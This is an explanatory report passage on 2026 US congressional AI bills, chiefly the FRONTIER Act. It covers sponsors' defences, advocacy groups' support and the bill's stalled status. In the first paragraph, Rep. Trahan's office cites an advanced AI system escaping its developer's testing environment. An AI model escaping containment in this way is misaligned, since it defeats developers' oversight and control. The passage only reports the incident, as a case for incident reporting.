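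The sponsors defended the bill as a compromise. Rep. Jay Obernolte said it focused oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models and would give them "clear rules of the road", according to his office. In its release, Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as the kind of incident that should not stay "behind closed doors".

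Some specialists outside Congress were more enthusiastic than ARI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in comments that Capitol Releases republished. Purser also asked for improvements. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also supported the bill.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by mid-September 2026. The June draft had no bill number, so it could not advance, and the sponsors had moved its Commerce provisions into the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee.

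Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The article's subheading describes a measure with transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. That description fits the FRONTIER Act but does not confirm that the bill was among the eleven. By Saxena's count, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the American Leadership in AI Act had received a vote of the full House.

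Two other reports that week explained the delay in different ways. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) emphasised the lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect them to move quickly. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
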